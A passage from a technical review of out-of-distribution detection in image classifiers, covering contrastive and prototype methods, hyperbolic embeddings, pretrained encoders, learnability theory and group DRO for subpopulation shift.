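The results conflict less than they seem to, because CIDER's main CIFAR-100 comparison did not test near-OOD images, where OpenOOD found CIDER weakest. The five test sets in that comparison contain house numbers, textures and scenes, all of which OpenOOD would class as far-OOD.

CIDER's far-OOD lead over the softmax score on CIFAR-100 was 12.4 points in the original comparison but only 2.7 in OpenOOD. The choice of test sets could account for most of this difference. OpenOOD leaves out LSUN and adds MNIST. Leaving out LSUN explains little of the drop, since the original figures still give CIDER a lead of almost 11 points on the three test sets that both evaluations used (SVHN, Textures and Places365). If those three sets behaved as they did in the original experiments, the OpenOOD averages would imply an AUROC on MNIST of about 63% for CIDER and 84.5%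 for the softmax score. Such a low result for CIDER is plausible, since Keshtmand and colleagues measured 62.5% for SupCon on the same pair of datasets.

Network size is another possible cause. For CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues used ResNet-34, while Zhang and colleagues used the smaller ResNet-18. A smaller network might separate 100 classes less well, and both groups got good results for CIDER with ResNet-18 on only ten classes. But CIDER also did worse than the softmax score on near-OOD images in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K tests, which used the larger ResNet-50.

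Training length may also have mattered. OpenOOD normally trains for 100 epochs on CIFAR but uses each method's official settings where possible, so it is unclear whether CIDER was trained for its original 500. On ImageNet-1K, methods without an official trained network were only fine-tuned for 30 epochs from a cross-entropy network. Too little training could leave an embedding close to its starting point, but that would not easily explain why CIDER then scored seven points higher than the softmax score on far-OOD images and seven points lower on near-OOD ones.

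No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes remains uncertain. The detection score also matters. On CIFAR-100 in OpenOOD, the same cross-entropy network had a near-OOD AUROC of 58.69% with the plain Mahalanobis score and 80.15% with the relative Mahalanobis score. SupCon can therefore beat cross-entropy when both use a Mahalanobis distance, as in the matched ResNet-50 experiments, while a contrastive method can lose to a cross-entropy network with a more suitable score.

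### Several prototypes per class

CIDER represents each class by a single prototype direction, which suits classes whose members look alike, such as apples, better than classes whose members look very different from one another. Later methods give each class several prototypes. PALM (2024) uses six per class and lets an image belong partly to more than one.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a fault in this approach. After training PALM on CIFAR-100, they found that 55 of its 600 prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class. The collisions involved similar classes such as leopards and tigers, roses and tulips, or buses and trains. In their own method, APEX, the number of prototypes varies by class, and training and detection proceed as follows:

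1. DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from a very large collection without labels, computes an embedding for each training image.
2. The program groups each class's embeddings into different numbers of clusters. It chooses the number with the lowest value of $N\ln n - 2\ln \hat L$, where $N$ counts the parameters, $n$ is the number of images and $\hat L$ measures the fit. With 500 images per class, each extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by about 3.1 to be worth adding.
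3. A new encoder trains on CIFAR-100 with that many prototypes per class. Its loss draws images towards their own class's prototypes and pushes prototypes of different classes apart.
4. During training, the program also rates each prototype by how close it is to its own images and how far it is from other classes. These ratings combine into a confidence for the class, $\text{Conf}(c)$.
5. At test time, the detector divides the Mahalanobis distance to each class by a factor that grows with this confidence, and takes the smallest result:

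$$S(x) = \min_c \frac{M_c(x)}{1 + \gamma\,\text{Conf}(c)} .$$

Here $M_c(x)$ is again the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, and $\gamma = 0.5$ controls the strength of the correction. A class with good prototypes therefore accepts inputs from farther away.

Peng and colleagues used the same five CIFAR-100 test sets as CIDER, and the same meaning of FPR95. They also tested networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

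| Method | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KNN+ | 60.2 | 86.1 | 37.9 | 92.7 |
| CIDER | 47.0 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 93.1 |
| PALM | 33.4 | 92.5 | 33.9 | 93.6 |
| APEX | 29.3 | 92.9 | 32.4 | 94.3 |

The largest improvement on CIFAR-100 is from CIDER to PALM, so most of the progress came from using several prototypes per class rather than one. Detection on Places365 also improved, with APEX reaching an AUROC of 84.9%. On ImageNet-100, the differences are much smaller, and CIDER is barely ahead of KNN+.

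The evidence for fitting the number of prototypes to each class is weaker. The average FPR95 was 30.1% with the fitted numbers and 30.8% when the researchers shuffled the same numbers among the classes. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 1.3 points. The fitted numbers removed every collision, while 18 remained with the shuffled numbers, but this had little effect on detection.

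The confidence correction itself may lower CIDER's FPR95 by only about one percentage point. Replacing CIDER's usual score with the corrected Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR95 from 47.0% to 43.4%, but in the original CIDER experiments, the plain Mahalanobis distance had already lowered it to 44.4%.

On a separate group of test sets that Peng and colleagues call near-OOD, the average AUROC was 72.3% for the softmax score, 77.2% for CIDER, 79.0% for KNN+ and 81.0% for APEX. Unlike in OpenOOD, all the contrastive methods beat the softmax score, but the test images were different, and results depended heavily on the choice of images. APEX wrongly accepted 65% of the unseen images in ImageNet-F and 27% in ImageNet-R. These sets are probably corrected and uncorrected versions of the same resized images. If so, resizing artefacts would explain part of the lower error on ImageNet-R. CIDER scored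 below KNN+, which agrees with the OpenOOD finding that spreading the classes apart does not help much with similar unseen classes.

Many of the older methods' results on the five far-OOD sets match the CIDER paper to the second decimal place, so they were probably copied from published values. The table therefore does not independently confirm CIDER's results, and the softmax baseline probably still had the shorter training.

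### Hyperbolic embeddings

CIDER, PALM and APEX all place classes on a sphere, where every class is equally far from the centre. Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, place them inside a ball with hyperbolic distances, which grow rapidly towards the edge. For a ball of radius one, the distance between two points is

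$$d(x,y) = \cosh^{-1}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right).$$

By this measure, a point halfway to the edge is 1.1 from the centre, a point 90% of the way is 2.9, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3. The extra room near the edge suits a tree, whose branches multiply as they move away from the root.

The method starts from a hierarchy of the known classes, such as animals, then mammals, then cats and dogs. It places general categories near the centre of a ball and the known classes near its edge, so that distances in the ball match the number of steps between categories in the hierarchy. These positions stay fixed while the encoder learns to put each image near its class. An unseen input that resembles some known classes should land between them, and one unrelated to all of them should land near the centre.

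The centre can signal an unknown input only if all classes are equally far from it. Suppose ten classes are each at a distance of 3 from the centre. The method computes class probabilities from $e^{-d}$, so an input at the centre gets 10% for every class and will look unusual even by its softmax score. If one class is at a distance of 2 instead, its probability rises to 23%. Existing methods tend to pull small branches of the hierarchy inwards in this way, so Kasarla and colleagues add a loss that keeps categories at the same level of the tree equally far from the centre.

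They tested the approach on 13 datasets with 13 detection scores and report that it beats ordinary networks with the same backbone, earlier hyperbolic methods and leading contrastive methods. Unlike SupCon and CIDER, the network receives a hierarchy showing which classes are related, so some of its advantage over contrastive methods may come from that information and not from the curved space. The tests leave out Mahalanobis scores, which assume Euclidean distances.

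### Large pretrained encoders

The networks above that were trained from scratch saw only the known classes. Another option is to use an encoder pretrained on a much larger dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared two such encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, with a network trained only on labelled ImageNet-1K images. All three used a vision transformer backbone. They froze DINOv2 and trained only a linear layer on its embeddings. CLIP needed no training on ImageNet because it can compare an image with a text description of each class, such as "a photo of a hen", and choose the closest.

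DINOv2 beat the ordinary network in every detection comparison and also classified more accurately. CLIP was much better at detecting far-OOD images, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. The researchers used only scores computed from the classifier's outputs, because most other scores did not work with CLIP's text-based classifier. They warn that a more suitable score might change the result.

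DINOv2 learned without labels, so an encoder does not need a supervised contrastive loss to detect unseen classes well. This comparison does not show that label-free training is better, because DINOv2 also learned from far more images. The backbone was not responsible either, since Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage in detection for vision transformers over ResNet-50 among networks trained only on ImageNet, although the transformers' classification accuracy was about five percentage points higher.

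Pretraining also changes what "unseen" means, because the large collections used to train DINOv2 and CLIP may well include pictures of the supposedly unseen classes. In the bird example, a detector built on CLIP might recognise the frog because CLIP's training data included frogs. That is useful in practice, but it is a different ability from detecting a class that was absent from the encoder's training data.

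### Which detector suits which embedding

Results vary with both the network and the score, so researchers have started to study the two together. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, including contrastive ones, and tested each with 21 detection scores on eight sets of unseen images.

The type of unseen image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and score explained another 21%, more than either the network or the score alone. Without near-OOD images, which most detectors identify poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%. Some scores with excellent results on a standard network, such as ReAct and SCALE, depended on activation patterns that other training recipes change. Detectors based on distances or on broader feature statistics were more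 stable.

More accurate networks were not reliably better detectors. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, then declined slightly. Later recipes gain accuracy partly by mixing training images, which compresses the embeddings and makes inputs from known and unseen classes overlap more.

When Krumpl and colleagues counted only known images that the classifier had labelled correctly, the softmax score had an average AUROC of 90.7% and the nearest-neighbour distance score 89.1%. When they counted only known images that it had labelled incorrectly, these averages fell to 67.7% and 84.0%. The softmax score therefore partly measures whether the classifier is right, so a comparison between the two scores will depend on how many known images the classifier gets wrong.

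Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for properties of an embedding that predict which scores will work. They compared 22 scores on two types of network, ranking them by AURC and AUGRC. On convolutional networks, which include the ResNets above, scores based on the logits were best for near-OOD images. For more distant images, scores based on class averages or decision boundaries became more competitive. On vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights, the best scores mostly measured how much of an embedding lies outside the directions in which the training data vary.

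These differences varied with the degree of neural collapse. Scores that use class averages or boundaries did better when each class formed a tight cluster aligned with the classifier's weights. When collapse was weaker, scores based on gradients or on reconstructing the embedding did better. The researchers described each network by eight measurements of its collapse, and networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70.

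They then used the measurements to choose detectors for a new network without any unseen images. A model trained on data from one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each ResNet-18 network. The best score on the list came much closer to the best of all 22 than any fixed choice did, reducing the shortfall by 55% for near, 75% for middle and 80% for far images. Much of this improvement comes from having eight scores to try, since random shortlists of the same length reduced the shortfall by 30%, 61% and 44%. A user without unseen images would still have to choose one score from the list. On fine-tuned vision transformers and a collection of ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

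The training methods in this study were variants of cross-entropy and did not include SupCon. In the CIDER experiments on CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour score with the Mahalanobis distance, which uses class averages. The share of unseen images accepted fell by 2.5 points for CIDER but rose by almost seven points for SupCon, although SupCon's tight clusters might be expected to favour scores based on class averages.

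## Why an unseen class can land among the known ones

Unseen classes that resemble the known ones remain hard to detect, whatever the network and score. Krumpl and colleagues found that results on such images varied less across networks and scores than results on extreme or synthetic images, which suggests a limit that a better score would not remove. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this limit comes from the whole approach, because a detector built on a classifier measures whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, and neither establishes whether the input came from another distribution.

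### Unusual inputs and inputs from elsewhere

Deciding whether an input $x$ came from the training distribution or another one requires the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the density of the known data and $p_{\text{out}}$ that of the unseen data. Training data provide information only about $p$. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with single-number inputs, where known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unseen inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2.

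A detector that models the known data perfectly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction. A detector that simply flags large numbers describes the known data very badly, but it detects these unseen inputs better. The AUROC values work out as follows:

| Detector | Unseen inputs centred on 2 | Unseen inputs centred on −2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags numbers far from 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Flags large numbers | 92.1% | 7.9% |

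The second detector is the best possible one for the first column and very poor for the second, and data from the known classes cannot show which column applies. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives a more general version of this result. If the unseen embeddings differ from the known ones by a shift $\Delta$ and both have covariance $\Sigma$, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score depends on $\Delta$ only through $\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$, the size of the shift relative to normal variation. For a given relative size, the direction of the shift does not affect the AUROC, although a detector designed for a known direction could do better by measuring only along it.

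The perfect model of the known data still reaches 85.5%, far above chance. The argument therefore shows that such detectors fall short of what is achievable, but experiments have to measure the gap. Li and colleagues trace the gap to two separate failures of the features.

### Features that do not separate the unseen class

A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. Its embeddings of dogs, which it had not seen in training, almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training didn't require the network to learn how cats and dogs differ, because features such as fur, which dogs also have, are enough to tell a cat from a truck.

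Scores based on a classifier's outputs have the same weakness, because the outputs are computed from the embedding. When Li and colleagues trained a small network only on automobiles and trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, show in a simple linear model why training drops such features. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and the input be $x = y\,a + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The encoder computes $z = Ax$, and training minimises

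$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert A\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with weights $w$, and the second penalises large weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the optimal $A$ maps those directions to zero. If an unseen input differs from a known one by a shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, then $A\delta = 0$ and both get the same embedding. In the two-coordinate example of Winkens and colleagues, the network could ignore the second coordinate, whereas here the weight penalty favours ignoring the perpendicular directions.

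Deep networks trained on many classes keep far more features than this. To test how well those features distinguish unseen classes from known ones, Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each network and each set of images from unseen classes, they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of known and unseen classes, then tested it on held-out images. The classifier was trained with labels marking each image as known or unseen, which an ordinary detector doesn't have, but it still could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, meaning that no detector using those features could avoid it.

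"Irreducible" is too strong, because the linear classifier is only a proxy for the best detector. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with one known class at −1, another at 1 and the unseen class at 0. No linear rule does better than chance, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates known from unseen perfectly. Linear classifiers are much more powerful in hundreds of dimensions, so the estimate is still informative.

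### Useful features among irrelevant ones

A detector can also fail to use information that the embedding contains. Suppose known embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and an unseen class differs from them by 3 in a single direction. The Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 97% when computed from that direction alone. Adding 99 directions in which the unseen class looks like the known ones lowers the AUROC to about 67%, and with a total of 2,048 directions it is about 54%. A detector that used only the direction that differs would still have an AUROC of 97%.

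To estimate this loss in real networks, Li and colleagues pooled the embeddings of known and unseen images and computed the pool's principal components, the directions in which it varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed almost all of the gap to the linear classifier.

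The choice of components did not carry over to other unseen data. With one of the vision transformers, the top 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images much worse. Someone who does not know which unseen inputs to expect therefore cannot choose the components in advance.

Some scores are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only known data. Li and colleagues tested two of these, the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with the part of an embedding that lies outside its main directions of variation. On ImageNet-OOD, both scores helped the ResNets but gave the vision transformers little or no benefit. The components chosen with unseen images did better in every case.

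Balachandran compared the two kinds of detector on embeddings from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The task was to detect CIFAR-10 images. A linear classifier trained on images labelled as known or unseen reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, which were fitted only to known images, reached 63.5%. The embeddings therefore contained most of the information needed to detect the unseen images, but the scores did not capture it. Some of that information may have come from ImageNet, which includes many of the objects in CIFAR-10, so a network trained only on CIFAR-100 might retain less.

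A mistake in building a test can look like either failure. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 32.6% for a detector of unfamiliar document types and traced the low score to memos, the supposedly unseen class. Memos were in both the network's training set and the detector's stored data, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

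### How far the argument applies to SupCon

Li and colleagues used ordinary classifiers in these experiments, but two steps of their argument do not depend on the loss. SupCon also does not train features to separate known classes from absent ones, and a detector fitted to its embeddings has no information about the direction in which an unseen class will differ. Overlap may be worse than under cross-entropy, because SupCon also penalises variation among training examples of the same class.

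SupCon might change the problem of irrelevant features more. It shrinks the variation within each class, so less variation is left to hide a real difference in cosine or nearest-neighbour distance. Mahalanobis distance loses much of this benefit because it divides by the variance in each direction, and it becomes unstable as classes collapse. So on unseen classes that are similar to known ones, SupCon should do relatively better with nearest neighbours than with Mahalanobis distance.

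An experiment by Yang, Kar and colleagues partly fits this prediction. They used eight datasets that each contain one kind of image, such as tissue samples, satellite photographs or food, and held out roughly a third of the classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the rest and tested them on the held-out classes and on entirely different kinds of image. Here, FPR95 is the share of known images that the detector flags when it flags 95% of unseen ones.

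| Unseen images | Score | FPR95: cross-entropy | FPR95: SupCon | AUROC: cross-entropy | AUROC: SupCon |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Held-out classes | Mahalanobis | 70.12 | 80.76 | 72.35 | 60.15 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 70.28 | 64.68 | 72.18 | 72.68 |
| Other kinds of image | Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 32.02 | 91.21 | 85.85 |
| | Nearest neighbour | 34.98 | 44.39 | 87.44 | 82.66 |

On held-out classes, SupCon's AUROC was 12 points lower with the Mahalanobis score and half a point higher with nearest neighbours. On other kinds of image, its AUROC was lower with both, so tighter classes did not make up for whatever features the network had lost.

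These results conflict with those of Keshtmand and colleagues, who found that SupCon outperformed cross-entropy on most pairs of datasets with a Mahalanobis score. The datasets may explain the difference. CIFAR's classes range from frogs to trucks, so a network needs varied features to tell them apart, whereas one trained on tissue samples needs only a few. In six of the eight datasets, the cross-entropy network's embeddings effectively used only about as many dimensions as there were training classes. Training Li and colleagues' linear classifier on SupCon embeddings would show whether the information is missing from them or merely unused.

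### When detection is learnable

A separate line of work asks whether any algorithm could learn to detect unseen inputs from known data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, define the goal as follows. Let $h$ be a classifier that either gives an input a known label or rejects it. Its error on known inputs is $R_{\text{in}}(h)$, its error on unseen inputs is $R_{\text{out}}(h)$, and if a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unseen, its total error is

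$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

Detection is learnable if some algorithm $\mathbf{A}$, given a sample $S$ of $n$ known examples, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_\alpha(\mathbf{A}(S)) - \inf_h R_\alpha(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every $\alpha$ and every pair of known and unseen distributions under consideration. The symbol $\inf_h$ stands for the lowest value that the available classifiers can reach or approach. With enough known examples, the algorithm must therefore come close to the best available classifier, whatever the unseen data turn out to be.

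This requires what they call the linear condition:

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The condition requires a single classifier to do almost as well on both known and unseen inputs as the best classifier for each. It fails when the two distributions overlap. Accepting every input may produce no errors on known inputs, and rejecting every input produces none on unseen inputs, but if some inputs can come from either distribution, any single classifier must make errors on one or the other.

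An extended version, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, adds a similar condition for AUROC. For a known distribution $P$ and two possible unseen distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, it requires

$$\alpha\sup_r \text{AUC}(r;P,Q_1) + (1-\alpha)\sup_r \text{AUC}(r;P,Q_2) = \sup_r \text{AUC}\bigl(r;P,\,\alpha Q_1+(1-\alpha)Q_2\bigr),$$

where $r$ is a rule for ranking inputs, $\text{AUC}$ is its AUROC and $\sup_r$ is the highest value that the available rules can reach or approach. The example with single numbers violates it. The best AUROC is 92.1% for unseen inputs centred on 2 and 92.1% for those centred on −2, but only 85.5% for an equal mixture. An algorithm sees the same training data in both cases, so it cannot approach 92.1% in both.

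Even when no input could come from both distributions, detection can be unlearnable if the available classifiers have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of their flexibility. Fang and colleagues proved that fully connected networks can learn detection without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and that a large enough network then suffices. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR's size, so the result offers little practical assurance.

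They also obtained a more useful condition for cases with bounded inputs and a finite number of possible known distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each known distribution and every $\epsilon > 0$, one classifier $h_\epsilon$ satisfies

$$R_{\text{in}}(h_\epsilon) \le \inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \epsilon, \qquad R_{\text{out}}(h_\epsilon) \le \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h) + \epsilon$$

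for all the unseen distributions that might accompany it. Whether this compatibility condition holds depends on which unseen distributions we admit. A bird classifier that might meet only vehicles could satisfy it, while one that might meet any animal might not.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri looked for other assumptions that make detection possible. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every distribution considered, from non-uniform learnability, a weaker condition where the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector but may need far more examples for some distributions than for others.

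| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap larger than $\tau$ between known and unseen inputs | yes | yes, if known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and either the known or the unseen distributions have smooth densities | yes | yes, under the same limit |
| No overlap, and known inputs fill a convex region and have a density | yes | no |

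When there is a gap, a simple algorithm accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training example, since no input from an unseen class can be that close, and rejects everything else. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$. Fang and colleagues likewise found that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds given a gap, enough data and some further conditions. They left open whether near-OOD detection is learnable.

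The gap between known and unseen classes has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Pictures of cats and dogs do not overlap as images, but the three-class network gave them overlapping embeddings. The encoder therefore created the overlap that makes detection unlearnable for a detector that uses only those embeddings.

### Pretraining, outliers and narrower claims

If networks learn too few features, training on more varied data should help, and Li and colleagues agree that it does. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, an ordinary ResNet-50 with the softmax score accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images. The largest DINOv2 encoder accepted 56.2%, or 44.8% with the highest logit as the score. But the linear classifier had an error of more than 5% on that encoder's embeddings, and the ordinary scores did considerably worse. Some other models improved sharply after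 pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but ImageNet-OOD is drawn from that larger collection, so their training had already included the supposedly unseen classes.

General-purpose features can also fail to separate an unseen class from the known ones. Yang, Kar and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. With the threshold set to catch 95% of entirely different images, the score wrongly flagged only 1.1% of known ones. Catching 95% of images from held-out classes of the same kind meant wrongly flagging 81.2% of known images, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary classifier. DINOv2's features easily separated satellite photographs from tissue samples but were poor at separating different tissues.

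They therefore combined the two sources of features. Their method takes DINOv2's embeddings, removes the directions that separate the known classes, and trains a ResNet-50 to predict both what remains and the labels. This training reduced the share of known images flagged as unseen from 70.1% to 59.1% in tests with held-out classes, and from 25.6% to 13.9% in tests with other images. They still consider detecting held-out classes from the same kind of image largely unsolved.

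Another approach is to train the network on examples from outside the known classes. Li and colleagues tested this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups. It did not recognise hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines, as unseen.

One way to get more relevant examples is to generate them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from an image of a known class, such as a panda, and use a language model to list the other things in it, such as bamboo. An image generator then replaces the panda with one of these, and a detection score guides the result towards the boundary between known and unseen. The researchers use the generated images to fine-tune a detector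 based on CLIP, which scores an image $x$ by

$$\frac{\text{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y})}{\text{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y}) + \text{sim}(x,\mathcal{Y}^-)} .$$

Here $\text{sim}$ adds up the image's similarities to a set of text labels, $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the known classes and $\mathcal{Y}^-$ contains other labels. A low value marks an input as unseen. Because the score compares known classes with alternatives, it is closer to the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p(x)$ than a distance to known data is. The reported improvements over existing methods on ImageNet are 2.80% in AUROC and 11.13% in FPR95. However, the main test sets include Places365 and Textures, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known objects in images from both sources. The approach also relies on the generated images and extra labels resembling what the detector will encounter.

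The remaining option is to make more limited claims about what a detector can do. Fang and colleagues conclude that no detector will work in every setting and that different settings need different algorithms. Balachandran calls Li and colleagues' work complementary and does not dispute their general point. If developers know which unseen inputs to expect, they can choose features and outliers to suit them and test the detector on examples. For unanticipated inputs, the theory guarantees success only under assumptions such as a minimum gap, and known data alone cannot confirm that the gap exists.

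## Keeping accuracy when the mix of known groups changes

Subpopulation shift changes the proportion of each group from $p_g$ in training to $q_g$ at test time, but not the distribution $P_g$ within each group. A classifier's accuracy $a_g$ on each group therefore stays the same, and its overall accuracy on any test mix is $\sum_g q_g a_g$.

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of images from a common group and 60% of images from a rare one:

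| Mix | Common group | Rare group | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 95% | 5% | 96.1% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Rare group only | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The last row is the worst-group accuracy, and accuracy can't fall below it for any mix of these two groups. A second classifier with 90% accuracy on both groups would score six points lower on the training mix, but it would be more accurate once the rare group made up more than about 21% of the inputs.

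Some researchers report accuracy on the equal mix instead. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses it because an average over groups is easier to analyse than a minimum, and finds that the two measures tend to rise together. However, the average can obscure low accuracy on one group. A classifier with 79% accuracy on both groups would have the same equal-mix accuracy as the one in the table, but its worst-group accuracy would be 19 points higher.

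### Why training on averages leaves rare groups behind

Standard training minimises the average loss over all training examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. A model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set would lose only 1.2 points of training accuracy. The background is also an effective shortcut, because waterbirds make up 23% of the training images but only 1.6% of those with a land background.

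Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the sources of such bias by splitting an image into core features $x_c$, such as the bird's shape, and attributes $a$, such as the background:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_c \mid y)}{P(x_c)} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_c)}{P(a \mid x_c)} \cdot P(y) .$$

They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. Skewed training data can distort the other two, which gives four basic types of shift:

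- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test, like water with waterbirds.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attribute values appear only in the test.

A large network can fit the rare group in training and still fail on it in the test. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds to minimise the average loss, and it apparently memorised the rare images without learning features that carried over to new ones. When they penalised large weights strongly enough to prevent this memorisation, accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in the test, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

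### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\,\ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\hat P_g$ for the training examples of group $g$. This is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats three steps:

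1. It picks a group at random, draws a training example from it and computes the loss $\ell$.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the group weights so that they add up to one.
3. It changes the network to lower the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.1 and 2.0, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After ten draws from each group, the group with the higher loss has 87% of the weight. Tracking the weights adds less than 5% to the training time. The method requires a group label for every training example but not for test inputs.

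The new objective makes little difference if the network can fit everything. A network with almost no loss on any training image has almost no loss in any group, so it already minimises both the average and the maximum. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with the labels "blond" and "not blond", group DRO at first had the same worst-group accuracy as standard training. The rarest group there is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Group DRO did far better once a strong weight penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly:

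| Dataset | Regularisation | Worst group: average loss | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Small groups still overfit more than large ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

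### Reweighting and resampling

A simpler remedy is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data, or to draw from all groups equally often. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Either approach needs the same group labels as group DRO, but the weights are fixed in advance instead of changing with the losses.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after tuning each one. They included MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a shortcut to "contradicts". The worst-group accuracies were:

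| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

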